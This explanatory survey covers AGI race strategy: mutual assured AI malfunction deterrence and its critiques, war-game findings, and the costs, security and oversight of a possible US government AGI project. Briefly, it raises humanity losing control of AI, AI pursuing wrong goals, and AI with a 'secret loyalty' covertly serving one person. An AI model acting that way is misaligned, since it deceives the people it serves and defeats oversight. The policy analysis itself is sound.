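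Writing with Matthew Rendall in October 2026, the same two authors grouped the dangers of a race into three: a rival could win it, it could trigger a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. They think the last is the most important and the least familiar to scholars of international relations. They also warn that developers will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. They want the United States to put safety first, partly through joint research with China, which might succeed even if a treaty to limit AI did not. This research would have some benefit even if China later decided to race, because a Chinese superintelligence that escaped control would threaten Americans too.

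As an alternative to racing or treaties, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare its armed forces to counter enemies that use AI. These measures would be useful no matter who built AGI first, but they would be enough only if Fearon is right that a well-prepared country could still defend itself against a superintelligent opponent.

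## Would rivals let one country finish first?

Rivals would probably try to slow a country that was about to build superintelligence alone, but it is much less clear that they could stop it or would risk a war to do so. The most widely discussed argument that they could stop it is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper agrees with supporters of a race that superintelligence could give its owner a decisive military advantage and that the United States must compete with China. But it opposes a Manhattan Project, arguing that a crash programme to build superintelligence first would provoke rivals into wrecking it.

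A Manhattan Project for AI makes sense only if rivals would let it finish, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they would not. Germany had no means of attacking Oak Ridge in 1944, even if it had known what the plants were for. An American superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites could see and that Chinese hackers and missiles could reach. China would also be in danger whatever the outcome, because the Americans could use a superintelligence they controlled to dominate China, and one they lost control of could destroy everyone.

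They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear superpower can attack the other without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect others to sabotage the attempt. The sabotage could become more severe in steps:

| Step | What a rival might do |
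|---|---|
| Spying | Find out how far the project has got |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoil the training of a model |
| Open cyberattack | Disable data centres or their power supply |
| Physical attack | Strike the data centres |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues believe MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, because their projects are so easy to sabotage. They want governments to make this position more stable by explaining in advance which projects they could not accept, building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and letting rivals inspect the centres.

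Deterrence is one part of the strategy. It would do little against terrorists, so the second part is nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI away from them. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track uranium, and companies would protect their model weights and train their models to refuse dangerous requests. The third part is competitiveness. The United States would make more chips at home to depend less on Taiwan, and would use AI widely in its economy and armed forces. The strategy allows a great deal of AI development, as long as no state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence.

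### Seeing the project

Deterrence fails if a rival cannot tell what it is supposed to deter. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, in which each side can see missiles coming. They suggest that a state might hide data centres underground or spread training over many sites. Even if the data centres were visible, a rival might misjudge what their AI could do.

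Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the data centres needed for frontier AI are too large and hot to bury easily, and that most laboratories are so poorly protected that a capable state can find out what they are doing. This addresses the worry about hidden data centres better than the worry about hidden abilities. Developers often cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software, and a model can improve after training when someone gives it better tools. A rival that stole the weights could test the model, but would then have less reason to attack because it would have its own copy.

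Inspections would help, but it is hard to see how they would begin. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. David Abecassis questions this in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. He argues that a state needs the inspections first, to know when to make the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can start with spying and add inspections later.

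### Drawing a red line

The clearest proposed red line is what Hendrycks and Khoja call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. This step could start an intelligence explosion. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, Hendrycks gave the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research.

Abecassis thinks this line comes too late, because an explosion might be over before a rival could respond. He also expects "salami slicing", in which a state moves towards the forbidden act in steps too small to justify an attack. AI already does most of Anthropic's programming, and no obvious event separates that from fully automated research.

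Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how devastating the attack would have to be, yet no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. States could likewise leave the line vague at first, then clarify it through talks or through small acts of sabotage that warn of larger ones.

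The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing, because a laboratory could automate the last part of its research without anyone outside noticing. Everyone would notice a national blackout, so both sides would know something serious had happened even if they hadn't agreed on a threshold.

Abecassis would set the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the number of them in one place, because outsiders can count chips more easily than they can measure a model's abilities. This would delay many of AI's benefits and stop anyone from developing advanced AI, whereas MAIM aims to govern how states develop it. Even before MAIM, in 2023, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI and wrote that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it.

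### Making a threat that others believe

A rival might be able to deter a country that threatens to attack its data centres. Wildeford and Delaney point to the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The threat to attack is also harder to believe because governments regard training AI as normal business and missile strikes on data centres as an outrage.

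Hendrycks and Khoja expect those norms to change once officials understand the danger. They note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject three RAND analysts' charge that threatening sabotage is coercive, arguing that the country seeking total dominance is the aggressor and a rival that sabotages its project is defending itself.

They add that sabotage can deter even if it can't be traced, since a government that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start. That is true if the sabotage works. But they also want early sabotage to serve as a warning, which is of little use if the target mistakes it for an accident or blames the wrong country.

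### Stopping the project

Even a determined attack might only cause a delay. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to the last good one, and they can rebuild a damaged data centre. Abecassis cites the best-known case of physical sabotage by software, the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. He also says he has watched American and Chinese teams sabotage each other's AI projects in tabletop exercises and has yet to see any attack halt development.

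The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr make a related objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. They argue that a state that gives in to a threat of sabotage loses its AI programme, and one that defies the threat and is sabotaged loses much the same thing, so it has little reason to give in.

This makes deterrence demanding. Suppose, for illustration, that a project costs 1 unit and success is worth 20. If losing the project were the only penalty, a government that went by the average result would give up only if sabotage had more than a 95% chance of working. If that chance were 50%, the rival would also have to inflict further damage worth more than 18 each time sabotage worked, nearly as much as the prize. This is why Abecassis expects MAIM to slide from denial (making the project fail) towards punishment (hurting the country in other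 ways). Punishment carries a greater risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. A government that feared sabotage would have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow its research, and it might avoid the riskiest methods. If it accepted those costs and refused all talks, its rivals would learn that it was seeking dominance. They also note that states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. That delay could be enough for a rival slightly behind, but it would not help one several years behind.

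### Keeping sabotage from becoming war

Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because each side has enough hidden or protected weapons to retaliate, so neither gains by striking first. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first, before its rival finishes. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic that kept the peace in the Cold War. He and his RAND colleagues had earlier warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other's laboratories in near-paranoia and be liable to misread what it saw.

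Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works by pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without a doctrine. They argue that agreed steps and inspections would at least give leaders alternatives to an immediate attack. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify.

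The comparison with Iran is limited because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The United States studied an attack on China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964 and decided against it, although China had not yet tested a bomb. Anyone attacking Chinese or American data centres today would face a country with hundreds of nuclear warheads or more.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are more sympathetic to deterrence than to racing, point out that better AI might make data centres very hard to hack or sabotage in secret, which would leave missiles as a government's only way to stop a rival. This is why Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects too well. MAIM therefore conflicts with the usual advice to protect models from theft, because the weaknesses that let in a rival state's spies may let in criminals too.

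Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite policy, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence-gathering, keep up with each other in AI, and prepare their societies for accidents and attacks. They would also hide, disperse and defend parts of their AI industries. He thinks this would be enough because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment threatens a country with total defeat. If he is wrong, hidden and well-defended data centres would look to a frightened rival like preparation for a secret attempt to build superintelligence first.

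### How likely is it?

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, put rough odds on the argument. He assumed that the United States was ahead and estimated three steps, each depending on the ones before:

- **China sees the danger (70%).** It expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence.
- **China acts (60%).** Its sabotage delays American AI by at least six months.
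- **The United States backs down (60%).** It prefers a settlement to the risk of a world war.

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works roughly as described. The result is sensitive to small changes, rising to 39% if each estimate is ten points higher and falling to 15% if each is ten points lower. Delaney listed an argument against the first step that was close to Fearon's, that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. He also thought China's establishment might find it hard to take speculation about a decisive advantage seriously. The November 2026 warning in *Qiushi* suggests that some in the party are now more open to the idea of very powerful AI.

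The odds of an actual war may be much lower. A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. In a RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged preventive war unlikely in absolute terms. They also found that a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from gaining one.

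The winner of a race to AGI may be more dangerous than its rivals, which complicates the case for racing. A country that had just built AGI would be at its strongest and would know that its lead might not last. The United States was in a similar position from 1945 to 1949, when only it had atomic bombs, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. In August 1950, after the Soviet test, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to secure peace. Truman's administration disowned the idea.

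Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from the RAND study that people in AI policy are in a trap, because leaders who understand how powerful AI could become may prepare for it better but may also be more willing to attack (Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*). Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM should want China to worry more about an American race, while someone who thinks the United States should race would rather reassure China that America does not mean to crush it. One way to do so would be to train American models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, although China would have to trust that nobody would later remove the rule.

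### What players did in war games

No state has yet faced this choice, so some of the evidence comes from games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses up to two policies and decides which AI research to pursue, openly or in secret. A facilitator works out the results of all the teams' moves together. If a team reaches AI on the scale of AGI, a dice roll helps decide whether that AI is safe.

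Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in "quite a few games" the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing, but they do not give a count. Usually a government and its companies attacked together, and a typical example was a Chinese cyber operation against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly for its chip factories, and the invasion slowed AI development but did not stop it.

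Agreements to slow down or build AI together were rare, and at least one side usually cheated. No team ever delayed using its most advanced AI for safety reasons, though the facilitator nearly always offered the choice. Several teams often finished in the same turn, so there was often no single winner. The facilitators came to believe that leaders would be less likely to be attacked if they had already promised to respect their rivals' independence. They admit that nobody knows how to make a winner keep such a promise.

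The games are better at showing how a conflict might start than how likely it is. The three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote about it, and they had written records of only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most players were young, educated Europeans and North Americans, many of whom worked in AI or were training to, so few could say from experience how Chinese leaders think. The rules also made AI advance quickly and rewarded teams for winning. Players could start a war just to see what happened, without living with the consequences as real leaders would.

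### What governments have done

Mazarr observed in his essay that neither Washington nor Beijing yet seemed to be thinking in terms of MAIM. American officials assumed they could stay ahead, and Chinese experts did not see a serious strategic disadvantage approaching.

American policy since then fits poorly with MAIM. In his June 2026 memorandum, Trump seeks a lasting advantage, which Chinese planners could easily read as the bid for dominance that MAIM is meant to deter. The memorandum's offer to help secure data centres also conflicts with MAIM, which depends on keeping them somewhat vulnerable.

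An American policy analyst has also proposed that Washington consider striking the data centres behind a Chinese AGI, possibly before China finishes building it. Data centres are already targets in war. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, two countries without nuclear weapons.

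## What would a government AGI project need, and would it be safer than private development?

A government AGI project would need the researchers, chips and data centres that private companies now control. It might be safer than private development if it protected its models better and stopped development when they looked dangerous. But it would concentrate power and give rivals one obvious target. The most direct comparison of the two approaches is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its best guess is that merging the Western projects would be "probably net bad", though it stresses that this is very uncertain.

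### What has changed since 1942

The government itself planned and scheduled the Manhattan Project and seldom used off-the-shelf parts, as the Washington Examiner points out. An AGI project would start with existing companies whose investors expect a return.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including some inside the government, doubted that officials could run a government AGI project day to day. Frontier AI changes quickly, and a laboratory has to hire and commit money faster than government agencies usually can.

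An AI model is also much easier to copy than a bomb. Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union needed four years to build the reactors and make the plutonium, whereas someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough chips to run the model.

Nuclear weapons have one use, and no government sells them to the public. Gibbons quotes two experts who wrote that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a general capability that anyone can use and improve. A government that built AGI would have to decide who could use it. Some customers would misuse the system if the government sold access widely, but if it kept the system to itself, the public would pay for AGI and get few of the economic benefits.

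Finally, the bomb project had a clear end point, which AGI lacks. An AGI project could therefore declare success too early or keep building more powerful systems long after reaching its original goal.

### Is AGI a "Manhattan Project" away?

Levin and Maas asked in 2020 how anyone could tell when AGI was close enough for a huge injection of money to produce it within a few years. They proposed six signs, and the evidence on these was mixed in late 2026:

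| Sign | What it would mean | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap | Researchers can list the problems that remain | No agreed list, and no agreed definition of AGI |
| Predictable returns | Researchers know how much ability extra computing power will buy | Partly |
| Importance of capital | Progress depends more on machines than on rare insights | Companies spend as if it does |
| Parallel work | Teams can try several approaches at once | Yes, at several rival companies |
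| Fast feedback | Researchers find out quickly whether an idea works | Yes in mathematics and programming, less so elsewhere |
| Behaviour of insiders | Laboratories seek and attract far more money | Yes |

Researchers can partly predict how much extra computing power will improve a model. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, cites "scaling laws", measured relationships between the computing power used to build a model and its performance. But Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that new abilities can surprise even a model's developers. A government could therefore be fairly sure that a larger model would be better without knowing whether it would be AGI.

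Company spending has changed the most since 2020. Levin and Maas reasoned that a laboratory that suddenly attracted much more money had probably found a way to use it. By that reasoning, the companies believe that spending more now leads to progress. But they also buy chips to serve paying customers, which would make sense even if AGI were decades away.

If an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would now be enough to build AGI, companies may already be funding one. Aguirre argues that an American crash programme would do little to bring AGI sooner, because investment in people and machines is already close to its maximum. He thinks it would mainly inspire a similar project in China and make international agreements much harder.

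### How large could a national project be?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. This is about six times the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy:

| Programme | Share of US GDP in a year | Equivalent in today's economy |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | 0.4% | $122 billion |
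| NASA at the peak of the Apollo programme | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| Four technology companies, 2026 | About 2.4% | $720 billion to $740 billion |

The first two rows come from *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. A wider count gives a larger total for the companies, five of which could spend up to $828 billion in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

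Some of this money goes abroad or pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But even half the four companies' total would be three times the Manhattan Project's peak share. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, matching the Manhattan Project's entire inflation-adjusted cost about every 13 days.

Berg and Ho estimated how large a model a national project could train if it combined the country's private computing power. They measured training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Their first calculation goes as follows:

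1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, and 80% of the money buys hardware.
2. Each dollar of hardware performs about 22 billion operations a second at first, and this improves by 30% a year.
3. The chips run for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, using a less precise number format that doubles the speed.

The result is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A second calculation, based on forecasts of Nvidia's sales to American companies, which total the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, gives about 3 × 10²⁹. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for the largest model when they wrote in July 2025.

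The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought power would not hold the project back, because developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. Much of that capacity was meant for other data centres, though, so the project would have to take it from them. It could not easily order more, because waits for heavy gas turbines run up to six years. The original Manhattan Project faced similar shortages and used an "AAA" priority rating to get its supplies first.

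Berg and Ho assumed ample money and political support. They warned that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that researchers usually need a series of smaller trial runs before a very large one. The deadline has also become harder to meet, because no such project had begun by December 2026. A project that started in 2027 could come close to meeting it only by taking over chips that companies already had.

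Pooling the companies' existing computing power would allow a training run four or five times as large as any one company could manage. The computing power behind the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling would save about one year. Berg and Ho thought the full project could save about two years. However, the companies would be unable to use the pooled chips to serve customers or test new ideas for 100 days.

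### Who would pay?

The Harrises doubt that Congress would pay for the whole project. When they wrote in April 2025, the four large cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure that year, almost a fifth of the spending Congress sets in its annual budgets. The companies plan to spend more than twice as much in 2026.

The Harrises would let private investors keep funding more capable models in return for a share of the revenue from those the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, research on controlling AI, and oversight, because investors have little reason to. The Harrises also want Congress to provide "no-year" money, which has no spending deadline, so that budget disputes would not interrupt the work.

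They think Congress might pay for everything the project needs if AI did something frightening enough, but that by then there would probably be too little time to build secure data centres.

### Routes to government control

Officials could gain control of AI development in several ways, some of which leave the companies largely independent:

| Route | What the government could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
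| Contracts | Pay for models, computing power or research, and attach conditions | A company can refuse, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms |
| Defense Production Act | Put its own orders first and direct scarce chips to the project | Courts or Congress might object to such a broad use |
| Security rules | Require staff vetting, isolated networks and protected data centres | Companies still decide what to build |
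| Merger | Combine the laboratories under government supervision | Owners have to agree on how to divide the revenue |
| Ownership | Buy or seize the companies | Probably needs an act of Congress, and staff can resign |

The Defense Production Act might let a president do far more than give government orders priority. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it also lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. If the president directed nearly all the most advanced chips to a government project, no company could train a frontier model outside it. That would effectively ban private AGI projects, although shareholders would still own the companies.

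Read literally, the act seems to allow this, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. One reason for doubt is that the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Congress also has to renew most of the act's powers periodically, so a project that relied on them could lose its legal basis.

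A project could also start as a small partnership with companies and grow. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests that such a partnership might at first aim to keep America ahead in AI. If officials later sought a decisive advantage over other countries, they might turn it into a fully nationalised project. The government could persuade companies to join by offering computing power, data and help with security.

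The Harrises expect a public-private partnership, probably under the Energy Department, which has experience with supercomputers, security and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Officials would set the general direction and monitor security and safety, while the companies' researchers did the technical work. If the laboratories merged, each company might receive revenue in proportion to its market value at the time. The Harrises warn that such a deal could let the largest companies shape the rules in their favour.

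Whether the government contracts with companies or runs its own laboratory affects safety as well as speed. A company under contract can refuse an order it considers dangerous or illegal, which the managers of a state-owned laboratory would find harder to do. Contracts therefore preserve a check on the government, but they also make it harder for officials to stop a reckless company.

### Protecting the laboratories

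The strongest argument for government involvement is security, because companies may be unable to keep out a determined foreign state by themselves. In November 2024 the Harrises toured an AI data centre that had cost about $2 billion, accompanied by former special forces soldiers and intelligence officers. One of the soldiers estimated that an attacker could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. The centre's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year.

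Spies might also tamper with equipment before it arrives. The Taiwanese company ASPEED makes about 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server's temperature and power. These chips are an attractive target because they have deep access to the rest of the machine and keep working when the server is switched off. The Harrises also found that most electrical substations contain Chinese parts that an attacker could use for sabotage.

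The Harrises' most alarming claims are hard to check, because many of their sources are anonymous and they removed details that might help an attacker. But the dependence on foreign suppliers is easy to verify, and government ownership would not end it quickly. A project that started in a hurry would have to buy the same parts as everyone else, and moving production to America or its allies would take years.

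Vetting staff would also mean trading expertise for security. The Harrises see a security risk in what they say is a large share of Chinese nationals among researchers at leading American laboratories. Excluding these researchers would slow the project and might send some of them to work for its rivals. The Manhattan Project faced a similar choice, since Los Alamos relied heavily on European refugees, including the spy Klaus Fuchs.

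It is less clear that merging the laboratories would improve their security. Forethought expects a single project to have fewer systems to defend and more government help. But it might also attract more serious attacks, and sooner. If it grew very large, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies would have had. Forethought concludes that a merger is more likely to keep models away from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended target and would have more reason to attack a single project.

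The government could protect AI companies without merging them. It could offer the same help to several companies, or refuse to let them train the most powerful models until they met strict standards, which they would have a strong financial reason to do. The security argument is therefore a much stronger case for government involvement than for a single government laboratory.

Secrecy would not protect a project this large either. Intelligence specialists told the Harrises that dividing it among several sites would not help much, because the links between the sites would be too vulnerable. The Harrises conclude that defence is not enough and that American agencies would have to disrupt rival projects from the start. That would give China another reason to sabotage the American project. The Harrises reply that China would probably also attack a private company that came close to superintelligence.

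### Would one project be more careful?

A single project would have no American competitor, so it would be under less pressure to cut safety tests. Its leaders could also stop all the country's frontier training without persuading several chief executives to trust one another. Barnett and Scher, who oppose a national project, agree that having fewer developers might make a later halt easier.

Forethought doubts the gain would be large. Teams inside the project could still compete for computing power and promotion, while safety laws could restrain rivalry between private companies. Competition also sometimes helps safety, because companies have a reason to look for faults in each other's models and may publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

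A merger might also lengthen the American lead over China, leaving more time for a pause. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories, perhaps more efficiently, and bureaucracy could slow the American project. If politicians had created the project to beat China, they would find it hard to explain a pause, even with a comfortable lead.

The Manhattan Project gives some support to this last worry, because it continued after the German threat had faded. An opinion article on the news site Common Dreams argues that wartime secrecy also suppressed the scientists' objections. An AGI project under similar secrecy might have the legal power to stop, but its leaders might never hear a good argument for doing so.

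#### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. She asks how to make such a project safer and proposes seven features:

| Feature | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report dangerous abilities quickly to the project's leaders, and the law protects whistleblowers |
| Pause protocols | Work stops at agreed levels of danger, and both technical staff and leaders can start an emergency pause |
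| Board oversight | Technical experts with legal authority from Congress approve or block important steps |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors check the safety work, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint |
| Geopolitics division | Specialists track rivals and plan for crises such as stolen weights or the threat of an attack |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check whether countries are keeping to an agreement on AI |
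| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI researchers may do unsupervised and directs some of their effort to safety |

Technical staff would have to report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list, and whenever effective compute grew by a set amount. Her examples come from the companies' policies, under which OpenAI retested its models at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. The difference matters in a very fast project. If computing power grew 10,000-fold, as in Berg and Ho's estimate, testing at every doubling would give 13 checks, compared with five at every sixfold increase.

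Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a faster channel for urgent warnings, modeled on CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to emergencies. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A separate channel would handle disagreements about safety. Someone who feared reprisals could argue their case through a representative, and the project would have to resolve the dispute rather than just record it.

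The board would be the hardest part to get right. General Groves answered to a few senior officials, and nobody outside the project could veto his decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board binding power over steps such as training a new model. But board members would have to understand the technology, see classified results, and be willing to stop a project the president wanted to finish. Their veto would be weak if the president could dismiss them at will.

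Most of these features do not require a government project. Congress could give a regulator the power to stop private training, or require companies to have independent boards and protect staff who raise concerns. The voluntary White House Accord already includes auditors and board oversight. A fair comparison would set a well-run government project against well-regulated companies rather than companies as they are now.

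### Power in fewer hands

Forethought opposes a merger mainly because of the power it would give to whoever controlled the project. Rival companies limit one another. They sell their best models to attract customers, which spreads AI's benefits, and they employ experts who can recognise wrongdoing elsewhere. A single project would make a coup easier because it could keep its best systems for itself and fewer outsiders would be able to discover a "secret loyalty". An AI with a secret loyalty has been trained to serve a particular person while appearing to serve everyone.

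The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, but it could later withdraw that permission. A private company would lose money and customers if it stopped selling access, but a government monopoly could stop whenever its leaders chose. For this reason, Forethought thinks rules for sharing power would be weaker than competition, even if Congress designed them well.

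Private development concentrates power too. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. An executive's decision to release a model won't kill people within half an hour, as a launch could, but it could eventually help others harm millions. According to polling she cites, most Americans are uncomfortable with one person having sole control of nuclear weapons, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use them first. A merger of the AI companies would replace several such executives with one government organisation close to the president.

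The Harrises would borrow safeguards from the nuclear chain of command, such as requiring several people to approve a major decision. They acknowledge that AI is harder to supervise this way. Officers in charge of nuclear weapons have few choices, mainly where to aim and whether to launch. Someone using a superintelligence could type almost any instruction, and a harmless-looking request might be part of a plan to seize power. The Harrises would therefore bar staff from working alone with the most persuasive systems. They also want overseers to speak directly to researchers, so that managers can't withhold bad news.

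They think a project needs these checks from the beginning, but that too many could slow it down or cause leaks. As AI took over more of the research, fewer people would know what the project was doing, and fewer could object. One frontier researcher told them that the most advanced work at a laboratory might eventually be in the hands of a single person.

A government monopoly would also be a single point of failure. If the only project chose a faulty method for controlling its models, it might use that method on every powerful system in the country. Several companies can try different methods, so one may notice a problem that the others missed. But one careless company may be enough to cause a disaster, and each additional company adds to that risk. Having more developers is therefore safer only if safety depends more on finding good ideas than on nobody making a terrible mistake.

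### Comparing the dangers

Barnett and Scher rated four dangers under a national project and under a "light-touch" policy, which resembles today's private development:

| Danger | Light-touch private development | US national project |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | High | High |
| Terrorists or other malicious users cause a catastrophe | High | Low |
| War between great powers | Medium | High |
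| A lasting authoritarian regime or other bad outcome becomes permanent | Medium | High |

On these ratings, a national project would reduce only one of the four dangers, malicious use, by keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them. It would make war and permanent dictatorship more likely, and the danger of losing control would stay high. The ratings are judgements, and they reflect MIRI's long-held view that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Someone who thinks extra time and care could solve that problem might expect a government project to reduce the danger of losing control too, if its leaders used their power to pause.

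Barnett and Scher also list seven ways a national project could fail:

- China could overtake it.
- Terrorists or rogue states could obtain its technology.
- It could cause a war.
- It could run into limits on chips or methods.
- Its AI could pursue the wrong goals.
- The AI might not provide a decisive advantage, for example because nuclear deterrence still worked.
- Its leaders could abuse their power, or politics could prevent them from using the AI to make the world safer.

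The project would have to avoid all seven to achieve its aim. If it had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each one, its chance of avoiding them all would be less than half. Barnett and Scher therefore prefer an international "off switch", meaning the laws, monitoring and technology countries would need to halt dangerous AI development together.

The list is a reason not to treat a government project as a safe default. It is a weaker argument for leaving AI to companies, because private development could fail in several of the same ways. The project's main distinctive benefit is keeping dangerous models from spreading, but strict security rules for private companies could provide much of that with less risk of dictatorship. Those rules would do less to stop a race between companies, which remains the strongest argument for a merger.

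Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines whether an AGI project run jointly by several governments would be desirable and what the best feasible version might look like. Such a project might reduce the fear that one country would dominate the rest. Forethought presents the series as unfinished work that it does not plan to continue.

### Aguirre's Apollo programme

Aguirre wants the government to spend on a large scale without trying to build AGI. He proposes an "Apollo project for controllable, secure, trustworthy systems", with four parts:

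- **Chips with built-in controls.** Governments could use them to monitor and limit large amounts of computing power.
- **Mathematical proof of safety properties.** Engineers would try to prove, for instance, that an AI system's off switch always works.
- **Secure software.** AI tools would rewrite existing programs in a form that engineers could prove secure.
- **AI for science.** The Energy Department and the government's main science and health research agencies would fund it together.

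The Genesis Mission already resembles the last part, though it began after Aguirre wrote.

Aguirre's plan depends on a distinction between AGI and "Tool AI". He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A tool lacks at least one of these. AlphaFold, for example, is far better than people at the narrow task of predicting the shapes of proteins, and training it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4. He thinks such tools could provide most of what people want from AI, including faster medical research, although some cures would take longer than with AGI.

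To prevent companies from building AGI, he would cap the computing power behind any AI system, starting at 10²⁷ FLOP for training. The largest training run in Berg and Ho's estimate would use 200 times that limit. His plan combines a national AI programme with a limit on AGI, whereas the congressional commission saw the programme as a way to reach AGI first.

Tegmark made a similar argument in his reply to the commission, accusing it of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that people could almost certainly control AGI. He said the country would be more secure if it used Tool AI in industry, science and defence. A Lawfare article draws a different comparison with Apollo and calls for the United States to lead in inventing AGI and spreading it through society. It argues that trying to lock up knowledge of AGI would probably fail and would hold back American progress. Aguirre, by contrast, wants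 strong restrictions on which powerful models companies can release.

The boundary between a tool and AGI may be hard to maintain. Aguirre admits that improving one of his three properties tends to improve the others, and that someone might easily make a very capable general system autonomous. Mathematical proof is also difficult to apply to large AI systems. In 2025 engineers could use it only for short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre was counting on better AI to extend it.

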